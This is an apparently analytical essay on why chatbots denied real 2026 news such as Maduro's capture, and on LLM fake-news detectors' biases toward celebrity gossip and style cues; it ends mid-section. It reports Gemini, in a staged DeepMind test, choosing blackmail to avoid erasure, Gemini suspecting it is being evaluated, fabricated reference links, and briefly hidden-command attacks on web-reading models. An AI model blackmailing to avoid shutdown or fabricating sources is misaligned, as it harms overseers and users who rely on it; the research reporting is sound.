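On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and flew him out of the country. Within hours Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about it. Gary Marcus quotes some of the answers in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and suggested that "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation" could have caused confusion. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or "hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

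*Wired* described the errors as expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). When they put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that the problem was inconsistent decisions about when to search, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots use an automatic system to decide whether a question needs it. The companies don't disclose how these systems work.

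The comparison is suggestive but inconclusive. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after Barrett, and OpenAI had apparently already fixed that error, so the later success may have been due to a patch. Perplexity gave *Wired* a different explanation for its own error, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer computing resources. If the dramatic wording triggered the flag, it contributed to the wrong answer, but through a filter that ran before the model had weighed any evidence.

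ChatGPT also made mistakes when it had access to the news. In a test for Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (5 January 2026), it drew on news articles about the capture but presented them as speculation. When the reporter asked whether the capture was legal, ChatGPT answered that the event was fictitious and that Donald Trump was not the sitting president. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture.

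Republic World gives the model's cutoff as 31 August 2025, seven months after Trump returned to office. If that date is right, the model's answer contradicted events that its training data covered, possibly because a model's training data contains far less text about the last few months before the cutoff than about earlier years. Its answers can therefore be out of date even about events before the cutoff.

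### Search results and lists of sources (February to April 2026)

In February 2026, a user who works with several models asked Gemini 3 Pro ordinary questions about current affairs and read the summaries of its reasoning. Gemini used web search, and when asked who led the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department), it correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it had described 2026 news about a second Trump term as suggesting "alternate reality or satire".

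When the user asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, as "fictional projections". When the user asked about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show*, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled information from the future. It planned to answer as if the results were true, and the user found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

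*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a case in Google's coding tool, Antigravity. The user asked Gemini to convert a website to another format. Gemini offered to add references for some statements about a war, but it had made up the links. Its explanation was that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several current, good-quality links.

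In April 2026, more than three months after Maduro's capture, ChatGPT was still telling one blogger that he was in power. The transcript appears in *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, on the blog In That Howling Infinite. The blogger listed CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and other organisations that had reported the capture. ChatGPT replied that the list might come from a faulty search summary, vandalised Wikipedia pages or fabricated articles. It cited "the absence of the expected global aftershocks", such as emergency sessions at the United Nations, as a sign that the claim was false.

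This argument would be sound for someone who follows the news. If the United States had captured a president three months ago, such a person would almost certainly have heard, so having heard nothing is strong evidence that it didn't happen. The likelihood ratio shows why the same argument fails for a model that has no current information:

likelihood ratio = P(no reports seen | it happened) ÷ P(no reports seen | it didn't happen)

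The ratio might be 0.001 ÷ 1 for the person following the news, but it is 1 ÷ 1 for a model that isn't searching and whose training data ended before January. The model would have seen no reports in either case, so their absence is not evidence.

ChatGPT had better reason to doubt the list. The blogger had typed the names of news organisations, and for a model that can't open their articles, a dozen names from one user are still only that user's claim. That would justify answering "I can't check this", but ChatGPT said that the capture had not happened.

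### The cues the models named

The models gave four main kinds of reason for doubting real news.

| Cue | Example | Could ordinary news have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A date after the cutoff | A system prompt dated November 2025; articles from 2026 | Yes |
| An unfamiliar product name | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 | Yes |
| An unlikely appointment | A Fox News host as defence secretary | Rarely |
| The size of the event | The capture of a president | No |

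The product names are the most useful clue to the cause of Gemini's errors. Companies release new versions of their software all the time, and a report of such a release involves no villain or coincidence, yet Gemini called these products fictional. Like the political news, they were new to the model. This favours a date mismatch, a conflict between the current date and the date the model assumes, over narrative drama as the main cause.

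A date can also work as a genre cue. In text written up to 2024, "November 2025" appears mostly in schedules, forecasts and stories set in the future. A model trained on that text could reasonably learn that a passage describing events of November 2025 in the past tense is fiction. This cue is reliable throughout the training data but fails once people use the model in late 2025. If this happened, the model may have learned the cue from forecasts and planning documents as well as from fiction. Nobody appears to have tested this.

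The evidence on ChatGPT is more mixed. In its replies to Morris and the blogger, it emphasised how extraordinary the claims were, and the early version judged the ABC broadcast differently from other news that was also too recent for it to know about. But only a swap test can show whether those reasons changed its answers.

ChatGPT's later explanations of its errors are weaker evidence still. In *The Whirl of Modern America* (2025), a blogger pasted Richardson's account into ChatGPT and asked it to comment. ChatGPT replied that the model in Morris's case had compared his statements with how institutions normally work and mistaken "unlikely for untrue". This may well be right, but ChatGPT had no record of what happened inside the model during Morris's conversation. It had only Richardson's description, from which anyone could have produced the same theory.

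In May, ChatGPT gave the blogger who argued about Maduro two explanations for denying that Zohran Mamdani, mayor of New York since January, held that office. It first said that it had relied on outdated information. After one more message, it said that it had "overcorrected" and had never had the evidence to reverse its position.

### Four explanations

Outdated knowledge accounts for most of the incidents, because nearly everything the models rejected happened near or after the end of their training data. It doesn't explain why they called the news false or fictional instead of answering that it was too recent for their training data to cover. The early version of ChatGPT gave both kinds of answer with the same cutoff.

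A failure to search would explain why ChatGPT denied the capture on 3 January and confirmed it on 5 January, and why Karpathy's argument ended as soon as he turned search on. But in February, Gemini searched and still doubted what it found. Mowshowitz mentions another user who reported that Gemini often doubted the date, and sometimes its search results, while working in the coding tool Cursor.

Blair attributes these errors to Gemini starting with a high estimate of the chance that it is being tested. She suggests that Google trained it too heavily on test-like tasks. She reports that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. Even on a casual coding task that needed no search, it put the chance that it was being evaluated at between 10% and 65% when she asked. The coding task is better evidence for her explanation because it involved no strange news, though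 asking about evaluations may itself raise a model's estimate.

This explanation can combine with the date mismatch. If a model treats the current year as 2024, a test is one way to account for an article from 2026. In February, Gemini cited the date in its prompt as evidence that someone was testing it. The mismatch may therefore prompt the suspicion, although a model already prone to treating prompts as tests would reach that conclusion more easily.

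Google DeepMind's interpretability team has studied the reverse case, in which Gemini correctly notices that a situation is staged but misreads its purpose. In one of three sets of tests, Gemini plays an AI at a fictional company and learns from emails that an executive who is about to erase it is having an affair. Gemini behaved unethically less often than its overall average when its reasoning described a staged situation as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described the situation as a puzzle or a simulation. In one run it called the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive "a classic puzzle setup", with blackmail as the solution. These plot-like details were good evidence that the story was invented, but they didn't show what the exercise was for. The researchers say their results don't show that Gemini's interpretation caused its behaviour.

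The last explanation is resistance to planted instructions. Attackers can hide commands in a web page for a chatbot to read and obey, and these attacks often depend on convincing the model that something odd is true about its situation. Training a model to resist them might also make it suspicious of surprising but accurate pages. This explanation is plausible for search results, but it fits Blair's case less well because Gemini doubted the date in the system prompt, where a model should expect trustworthy instructions. No experiment in these reports tests the idea.

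### Dull and dramatic news from the same week

The incidents lack an obvious control. To find out whether drama matters, a tester could ask a model without search about real events from the same week, some dull and some dramatic, all after its cutoff so that the date mismatch is equal. If the model denies 40% of both kinds, drama makes no difference. If it denies 5% of the dull events and 40% of the dramatic ones, the date alone can't be the cause. Denial rates of 40% for dull events and 70% for dramatic ones would suggest that both contribute.

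The tester would also need false reports of each kind to distinguish a change in criterion from a change in sensitivity. If search is turned on, the model should receive the same number of articles about each event. The capture of a president gets far more coverage than a change in parking charges, so an unrestricted search could hide the effect of drama.

Two of ChatGPT's errors come close to such a comparison. Mamdani took office as mayor on 1 January 2026, two days before Maduro's capture, and in April ChatGPT denied both events. When the writer Abe Gurko, whose article In That Howling Infinite reprints, mentioned the mayor in passing in a draft, ChatGPT told him that Eric Adams still held the office. It also told the blogger that Sanae Takaichi was not prime minister of Japan, though she had held the post since October 2025. Changes of leader are routine, but ChatGPT rejected these two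 as firmly as it rejected a military raid.

This also supports the date mismatch explanation, but the evidence comes from only a few conversations with two users. The transcripts don't show whether ChatGPT searched, and we don't know how many equally recent events it accepted in the same weeks.

### How chatbots with search do now

Web search gives chatbots more current information, but it also exposes them to false reports. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes a study in which NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots repeated false claims twice as often as they had a year earlier. Over that year, their makers had given them web access and made them less likely to decline questions, which made them more useful for some questions but easier to mislead on others.

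In February 2026 Stanford researchers tested six commercial chatbots on that day's news (Stanford HAI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, 2026). Over 14 days, they wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC reports in six regional services. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7%, in the same month that a user found it treating search results as satire. This fits the user's experience that the model's doubts usually stayed in its reasoning. However, the questions assumed that the events had happened, so the models had little opportunity to call the news fictional. In a separate check without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower.

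Most of the errors came from failing to find the right source. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% occurred because the model couldn't find a relevant page and 32.7% because it answered from a page on the same topic with different facts. Models almost always answered correctly when they found the correct source. In one case, a BBC Hindi article listed India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but a model answered 10% based on an English-language industry site that listed 10–12%. Accuracy averaged 79.3% on the Hindi questions and at least 88.9% in each of the other regions.

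The models did much worse when a question contained a mistake. The researchers changed one detail, such as who had said something, in some of the questions about the US and Canada. The four models tested on these had scored 88–96% on the normal questions, but Grok 4 scored 70% on the altered ones and GPT-5 scored 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. In these errors the models accepted something false, whereas in the previous winter's incidents chatbots had rejected real news.

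NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. In July, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

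NPR counted both muddled and plainly wrong answers as failures. It found that the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

The sources a chatbot finds seem to affect its answers. State-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate audit by NewsGuard, Microsoft's Copilot answered a similar question by citing an article from a network of fake news sites. Neither result separates the effect of the source from that of the wording or topic; that would take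 a controlled experiment.

All 15 stories were false, so the NPR test didn't measure false alarms, the kind of error that Morris and Barrett encountered.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded chatbots mistaking real material for fake and fake material for real. From February 2026, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims they were checking, shortly before publishing each article and again afterwards. In five months they found 39 major errors, most of which involved accepting a fake or misidentifying real footage. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model said that an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window was real.

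Only four of the 39 entries on Full Fact's list are denials of something real, and none involves an especially dramatic claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro twice said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. Grok said Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, and that the party Reform UK had not promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

The proportion is hard to interpret because the claims that fact-checkers choose give a chatbot few chances to deny something true. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel rather than the apps most people use. Google said its Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

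## True celebrity news judged fake

Most of the real news that chatbots denied in 2025 and 2026 was too recent to be in their training data. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, avoided this problem by using older news. Lai gave four leading models of the time 1,800 true articles from a collection that first appeared in 2018 and asked whether each was real or fake. The models saw only the text of each article and couldn't search the web.

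Of these articles, 1,421 were entertainment gossip, such as Brooke Burke's divorce or Katy Perry and Orlando Bloom's holiday in the Maldives. The other 379 were hard news, meaning reporting on public affairs such as politics and crime. Because the collection was about celebrities, its hard news often was too, such as a toxicology report on the singer Prince and an arrest warrant for the actor Rose McGowan.

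| Model | True gossip judged fake | True hard news judged fake | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The first two gaps are too large to be chance. Their 95% intervals run from about 7 to 13 points for DeepSeek and from 5 to 13 for GPT-5.2.

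Claude and Gemini hardly ever rejected a true article of either kind. They may remember the events better or judge the text better, but a model that called almost everything real would also reject few true articles. DeepSeek is the only model for which Lai reports the share of fake articles caught, so low false-alarm rates alone don't show that Claude and Gemini are better judges.

DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 judged the same 135 true gossip stories fake. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared about 52. Something about those stories evidently leads both models to reject them.

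### How the articles got their labels

To build the collection, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018, *FakeNewsNet*) needed both true and fake stories. For true stories, they took articles from E! Online, an entertainment site they considered trustworthy, and counted all of them as real without checking each one. For fake stories, they used Gossip Cop, a website that checked celebrity news and scored it from 0 to 10. They counted any story scoring below 5 as fake, which covered almost 90% of the stories the site rated.

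Gossip Cop's own evidence was sometimes thin. Columbia Journalism Review's *Gawker Ranks the Rumor Mills* (2010) describes an *In Touch* story that quoted "insiders" about a secret plan to improve Britney Spears's image. Gossip Cop rejected the story on the word of an unnamed source close to Spears. Its founder, Michael Lewittes, said his sources were better than the magazines'. He also admitted that a celebrity had once told the site on the record that she wasn't pregnant, then told a television show the opposite the next day.

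Gossip Cop didn't link to the stories it rejected, so Shu and colleagues removed the denial from its headlines and searched for the result. "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring" became a search for Aniston wearing it. Such a search could return another article that denied the rumour, which would then be labelled fake. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. But mistakes at E! Online could explain DeepSeek's whole gap only if the share of articles affected were about ten percentage points higher for gossip than for hard news.

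DeepSeek also sorted the articles into genres. Its labels matched those of two human coders on 93% of a sample of 400, and GPT-5.2, which did none of the sorting, showed a similar gap. The genre definitions are a bigger problem than the accuracy of the labels, because DeepSeek's instructions described hard news as factual and neutral in tone, and gossip as exaggerated, emotional and focused on celebrities. The two groups therefore differ in both topic and style.

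Hard news and celebrity news probably also differ in their source evidence. Lai's examples of hard news rely on forensic findings, court procedure and an institution's new rules, whereas a report of a couple's holiday may rely on someone who saw them. A model could therefore rate hard news as more likely to be true even if genre had no effect on its judgments.

### The same stories in a sober style

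To test style separately, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the true gossip articles as hard news, keeping the main claims. All four models then judged both versions.

DeepSeek labeled five originals and five rewrites fake. On the rewrites, it corrected three of its errors and made three new ones. GPT-5.2 labeled 11 originals and 16 rewrites fake, correcting two errors and making seven new ones. Claude's errors rose from one to two, and Gemini's from none to one.

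This result is weak evidence that sober prose makes GPT-5.2 more suspicious. Only nine of its answers changed, split seven to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if rewriting had no effect. The result is better evidence against the idea that style explains GPT-5.2's whole gap. If it did, rewriting should have lowered the model's error rate by about 9 percentage points, but a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a 1-point fall to a 21-point rise.

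For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives an interval from a 10-point fall to a 10-point rise. Five errors are too few to tell whether style accounts for nearly all of its gap with hard news or none of it.

The rewrites also changed more than the style. They averaged 139 words, down from 231 in the originals, and kept only about half of the names. A rewrite that leaves out the spokesperson who confirmed a divorce removes source evidence while making the prose more sober, and the effects of those two changes could cancel out. Lai checked ten pairs by hand and judged that nine kept the key facts well enough. She treats the swap as a diagnostic test and doesn't claim that it isolates style.

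### Asking for an expert in celebrity news

Lai then changed the instructions instead of the articles. She tried four new prompts in a pilot, and only one looked promising. In that prompt, she told the model that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and should judge the article only on its specific claims.

Before testing this prompt on the 249 true gossip articles that DeepSeek had called fake, she ran the original prompt on them again. The labels of 94 articles (37.8%) changed to "real", even though she had set the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make answers repeatable. The expert prompt corrected 77 of the 155 labels that were still "fake", about half.

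DeepSeek identified 53.9% of 347 fake entertainment articles with the expert prompt and 51.3% with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. The expert prompt therefore didn't simply make the model more lenient.

The rerun included only articles that DeepSeek had got wrong, so any change had to be an improvement. If none of the other 1,172 gossip articles would have changed, its false-alarm rate on a second run would be 10.9%, but if 8% of them had changed to "fake", the rate would have stayed at 17.5%. The same selection makes the expert prompt look better, because some of the 155 would probably have changed on a third run with the original wording. Running both prompts in one session, as Lai did, reduces this problem but can't remove it.

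In the pilot, the expert prompt corrected three of GPT-5.2's 33 errors but turned seven correct answers into errors. The other prompts also caused more errors than they corrected, including a prompt with a reminder that people can often check celebrity events through public records and official statements.

The DeepSeek result is the study's best evidence that a genre's standing matters separately from its style. The article and the model's knowledge of the people in it were the same under both prompts. The new prompt mainly changed how the model approached this kind of journalism. It also included an instruction to focus on the claims, but a prompt with only that instruction did less well in the pilot.

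### The reasons the models gave

Each model had to add a one-sentence reason to its answer. Lai sorted the reasons for 85 false alarms, 60 from DeepSeek and 25 from GPT-5.2.

| Main reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody can check claims about private life | 29 |
| Entertainment journalism is unreliable | 21 |
| Both | 6 |
| Other or unclear | 29 |

The proportions are only suggestive, because one person did the coding and Lai had chosen the cases partly based on their results under the new prompt. The model also had to give its label before its reason, so the reason may have been an after-the-fact justification.

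The first reason supports "I can't tell" better than "fake", but the prompt allowed only "real" or "fake". Models also had to give a credibility score between 0 and 1, which might have captured the doubt. DeepSeek's scores for true gossip averaged 0.94, even though it labeled 17.5% of these articles fake. If the average covers the same articles, those labeled fake must have averaged at least 0.66. DeepSeek may have scored its confidence in its verdict rather than the article's credibility.

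Many claims about private life are easy to check once a model can look things up. A divorce, for example, leaves court filings, and a representative may confirm it. *ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detection system that searches Wikipedia and the web for the people and organisations in an article before several copies of a model debate whether it is true. On Gossip Cop's stories and a set of political news, the system did better than earlier ones that worked without labelled examples.

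Their system also treats style as a possible sign of fake news. One of its parts examines superlatives, emotional language and signs of clickbait, and labels each group of features as suggesting either real or fake news. In celebrity journalism, true stories have these features too.

### What a "fake" flag is worth

DeepSeek caught 51.3% of the fake entertainment articles and wrongly rejected 17.5% of the true ones. Using the formulas for sensitivity and criterion from earlier,

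d′ = z(0.513) − z(0.175) = 0.033 − (−0.935) ≈ 0.97

c = −½ [0.033 + (−0.935)] ≈ 0.45

A sensitivity of 0.97 is modest. It is approximate because the two rates come from different sessions, and it would be about 1.3 with a false-alarm rate of 10.9%. The positive criterion means that DeepSeek was biased toward answering "real". So it calls gossip fake more often than it does hard news, but it still calls nearly half of the fake gossip real.

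In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that participants were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true.

How much a reader should trust DeepSeek's "fake" label depends on what share of the articles are fake. The table applies DeepSeek's two rates to 1,000 entertainment articles.

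| Share that are fake | Fakes flagged | True articles flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 257 of 500 | 88 of 500 | 75% |
| 24% | 123 of 240 | 133 of 760 | 48% |
| 5% | 26 of 50 | 166 of 950 | 13% |

The middle row uses the proportion of fakes in the whole Gossip Cop collection. If 5% of articles are fake, most flags are wrong because true articles outnumber fakes by 19 to 1. DeepSeek would judge 81% of the articles correctly, while a program that called every article real would judge 95% correctly but catch no fakes.

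AI fact-checks that call true statements false can also make readers less likely to believe true news, according to earlier research cited in *Unequal Verdicts* (2026). A website that published DeepSeek's labels might therefore reduce readers' trust in 166 accurate stories while warning them about 26 fakes.

### Bias or a reasonable prior

There is good reason to distrust celebrity rumours. In 2010 the website Gawker checked 20 months of reports of break-ups, marriages, pregnancies and similar events in five American weeklies. According to the European Journalism Observatory's *Best of the Worst*, Gawker used official statements and legal separations to verify break-ups, and accepted a wedding or engagement if the magazine's date was within a week of the real one. Consumerist's *Which Tabloids Give You The Most Lies For Your Buck?* (2010) lists the share of each magazine's reports that were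 accurate: 59% for *Us Weekly*, 34% for *Life & Style*, 21% for *In Touch*, 14% for *OK!* and 12% for *Star*.

A reader who knows only the text of a rumour and that it came from one of these magazines should usually expect it to be false. But the figures probably make celebrity journalism look worse than it is. They cover unconfirmed rumours, so a true report of a split that the couple never announced would presumably count as wrong. Columbia Journalism Review noted that Gawker also left out *People* because it "very rarely got anything wrong". Accuracy within the genre therefore ranges from 12% to near-perfect, which makes genre a crude substitute for the outlet's record.

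*People* also shows how far a genre's reputation can differ from the accuracy of a publication in it. In a 2004 Pew Research Center survey, 25% of respondents said they believed almost nothing in *People*, compared with 8% for *USA Today*. Slate (2004) argued that respondents were judging the magazine by the tabloids sold next to it at supermarket checkouts, since *People* employed many fact-checkers. Respondents could rate a publication without having read it.

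This kind of distrust can protect people who deny true stories. When the *National Enquirer* correctly reported an affair by John Edwards, a candidate for US president, he dismissed the stories as "tabloid trash". The American Journalism Review suggests that Edwards might have left the 2008 race earlier if the mainstream media had confirmed the reports in time.

Lai leans towards bias as the explanation. On her reading, the models reproduce a ranking within journalism that treats hard news as serious and entertainment as lesser. But a higher false-alarm rate for gossip than for hard news doesn't establish this, because an unbiased judge can produce the same gap.

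In the earlier example of a news agency and a social media feed, plot-like reports are usually true at the agency and usually false on the feed. A judge who applies Bayes' rule to both therefore rejects none of the agency's true reports but 20% of the feed's true reports.

Researchers have argued over the same problem in criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased because it wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its makers replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group can have a higher false-alarm rate because it faces a lower threshold for being rated high-risk, which would be discrimination, or because it has a higher base rate of reoffending.

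*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* goes further and argues that a perfectly fair algorithm can have unequal false-alarm rates even when the base rates are equal. Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that an unequal rate can be evidence of bias, but how strong that evidence is depends on what else is known about the system and its task.

The most useful missing figure for DeepSeek is the share of fake hard news it catches, because its results on true articles fit two explanations equally well. If the share were 32%, its sensitivity would be the same for both genres, and the gap would come entirely from a greater readiness to call gossip fake. If it were 71%, its criterion would be the same for both, and the gap would mean that it is worse at telling true gossip from false.

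The expert prompt provides some indirect evidence that DeepSeek's extra tendency to judge gossip fake was partly unjustified. If that tendency had been helping DeepSeek catch fakes, reducing it should have let more of them through. With the prompt, DeepSeek accepted many true stories it had previously judged fake, and it caught at least as many fakes in the sample. This argument doesn't extend to GPT-5.2, because no prompt removed the tendency in that model.

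Swapping the genre label on both true and false reports would test for bias directly. *Unequal Verdicts* makes this kind of swap for gender, giving models identical political statements with male, female or neutral job titles for the speaker. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) runs a similar test on news, showing models pictures of the same articles in a broadsheet or tabloid layout, with a real brand, an invented one or none. The unbranded versions measure the effect of layout alone.

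None of this evidence links the distrust to fiction. A model could have learned that distrust from open claims that celebrity news is often wrong, such as Gawker's ranking, politicians' complaints about tabloids or fact-checks like Gossip Cop's.

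## False news rewritten in the style of trusted outlets

When Lai had true celebrity stories rewritten as hard news, few verdicts changed. People who spread false news have more reason to rewrite their stories this way, because a detector that treats lurid writing as a sign of falsehood might miss a hoax written in sober prose. Researchers began testing this tactic with language models in 2023, but earlier work had already suggested that it would succeed.

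### What writing style can detect

*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,627 articles that nine political publishers posted shortly before the 2016 US election. Three publishers were mainstream and six were hyperpartisan, meaning extremely one-sided. BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked each article. The researchers counted an article as fake if it was mostly false or a mixture of true and false.

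"A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News" trained a classifier on features such as common words, parts of speech, readability and the share of quoted words, then tested it on publishers it hadn't seen. The classifier caught 89% of the hyperpartisan articles, and 69% of the articles it flagged were hyperpartisan. Its F1 score, which combines these two shares, was 0.78. It also recognised satire well, with an F1 of 0.81. Its F1 for telling fake from true articles within the hyperpartisan publishers was only 0.46, lower than the 0.56 it would have scored by flagging every article as fake.

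The journalists' counts help explain the difference. Hyperpartisan publishers produced 291 of the 299 fake articles, but also 458 true ones. Rejecting everything from these publishers would have caught nearly all the fakes but thrown out more true articles than fake ones. Across the whole collection, 36% of true articles and 97% of fake ones came from hyperpartisan publishers, so coming from one is evidence that an article is fake, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.37 for true against fake. Once the reader knows that the publisher is hyperpartisan, the style adds little evidence about whether the article is true.

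Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, found a similar limit with machine-written text. They fine-tuned a detector built on Grover, a language model trained on news. It could then recognise articles that contained a single machine-written sentence (F1 of 0.94), but it was much worse at judging whether such sentences were true. When Grover added a sentence to a CNN article, the detector's accuracy was 71%, falling to 62% when the false additions were short.

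They also altered *New York Times* articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and inserting it in others, which reverses facts but barely changes the style. The detector was 53% accurate at spotting articles with one deletion and one insertion, and 65% accurate with five of each.

A detector can also learn a style cue that makes it reject true news. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on true articles written by people and fake articles written by people or ChatGPT. One detector was RoBERTa-Large, a fairly small language model that researchers often train as a classifier. It judged 81% of the true celebrity articles correctly, but only 24% of true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased.

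Every machine-written article in the detector's training set was fake, so it learned to treat machine prose as a sign of falsehood. When the researchers added paraphrased true articles to the training set, accuracy on such articles rose to 91%. The cue has an unusually clear origin in how the researchers assembled the labelled news, rather than in fiction.

### Swapping the styles of true and false news

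Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested 13 detectors on false articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in the style of CNN and true ones it had rewritten in the style of the *National Enquirer*. Some detectors were small models trained on labelled news. Others were larger general models that the researchers prompted to say whether an article was real or fake.

The articles came from three collections, each half true and half false: political news from PolitiFact, celebrity news from GossipCop, and LUN, whose false half consists of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The scores below, from before and after the rewrite, are averages of the F1 scores for fake and real news, out of 100.

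| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained) | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (prompted) | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B (prompted) | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| SheepDog (trained on restyled copies) | 88.4 → 81.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

LLaMA2-13B had the largest drop, 38 points on LUN, while the ordinary trained detectors lost between 3 and 32 points. Random guessing would score about 50, and giving every article the same label would score 33.

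This test is harsher than what most detectors would face in practice, because the experiment disguised fake news as CNN reporting and also rewrote true news as tabloid stories. Someone spreading a hoax would do only the first. A detector that relies on style then misses fakes and rejects true articles, and the combined score doesn't show how much each kind of error contributes.

The rewrites may also have changed some claims. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check a related set of sober rewrites, and by its assessment the central claim was the same in both versions in 86% to 89% of cases. In an example they print, the sober version adds "allegedly" to a flat statement. An allegation is easier to defend than the original claim, so a detector that is less likely to label it false may be responding to the changed claim rather than the style.

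### Training on several versions of each article

SheepDog, in the last row of the table, is the remedy that Wu and colleagues propose. It trains a detector to give the same verdict however an article is written:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article in two sober tones ("objective and professional" and "neutral") and two lurid ones ("emotionally triggering" and "sensational"). Training uses one of each kind, chosen at random.
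2. The detector, usually RoBERTa with a small classifier on top, estimates the probability that each of the three versions is fake.
3. Training penalises wrong verdicts on the original, as well as any difference between that verdict and those on the two rewrites.
4. GPT-3.5 also picks out each fake article's problems from a list of four, such as a lack of credible sources. The detector learns to predict these problems too.

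The total penalty is the sum of three parts:

L = L(verdict) + L(style) + L(problems)

L(style) measures how far the detector's probabilities for the two rewrites are from its probabilities for the original article, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the detector gives all three versions the same probabilities. Since lurid and sober copies of the same article share a label, tone no longer predicts the label, and the detector has to rely on features that the rewriting doesn't change.

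Nearly all of SheepDog's improvement comes from the restyled copies. On the restyled LUN articles, SheepDog scored 85.6. It scored 84.8 without the list of problems, but only 53.3 without the restyled copies, barely better than ordinary RoBERTa. The gains on the other collections were only 3 to 5 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that LUN differs because satire, hoaxes and propaganda have distinctive styles, and because its test articles come from publishers not in the training set.

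SheepDog learned to ignore the kinds of rewriting it was trained on, but this only partly protected it against other kinds. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to make true articles sound negative and fake ones sound positive without changing the facts. On PolitiFact, this lowered RoBERTa's score by 21.5 points and SheepDog's by 11.5.

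SheepDog did worse still on neutral rewrites of GossipCop articles. It labelled 96% of the fake articles as fake, but also 93% of the true ones. The researchers' own detector, AdSent, rewrites every article in a neutral tone before training and testing. It scored 78 on the same articles, compared with SheepDog's 40, though it also uses a much larger model.

### Four shortcuts

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat style as one of several shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the labels in a training set but don't make a claim true or false. They studied four shortcuts that researchers often use to improve detectors. For each one, they trained detectors on articles in which the feature matched the label, then tested them on articles with the opposite pairing. For example, if the fake training articles were negative in tone and the true ones positive, the fake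 test articles were positive and the true ones negative.

These are the results on GossipCop for DeBERTa, another small trained model. The third column shows its accuracy after training on a random sample of the same size.

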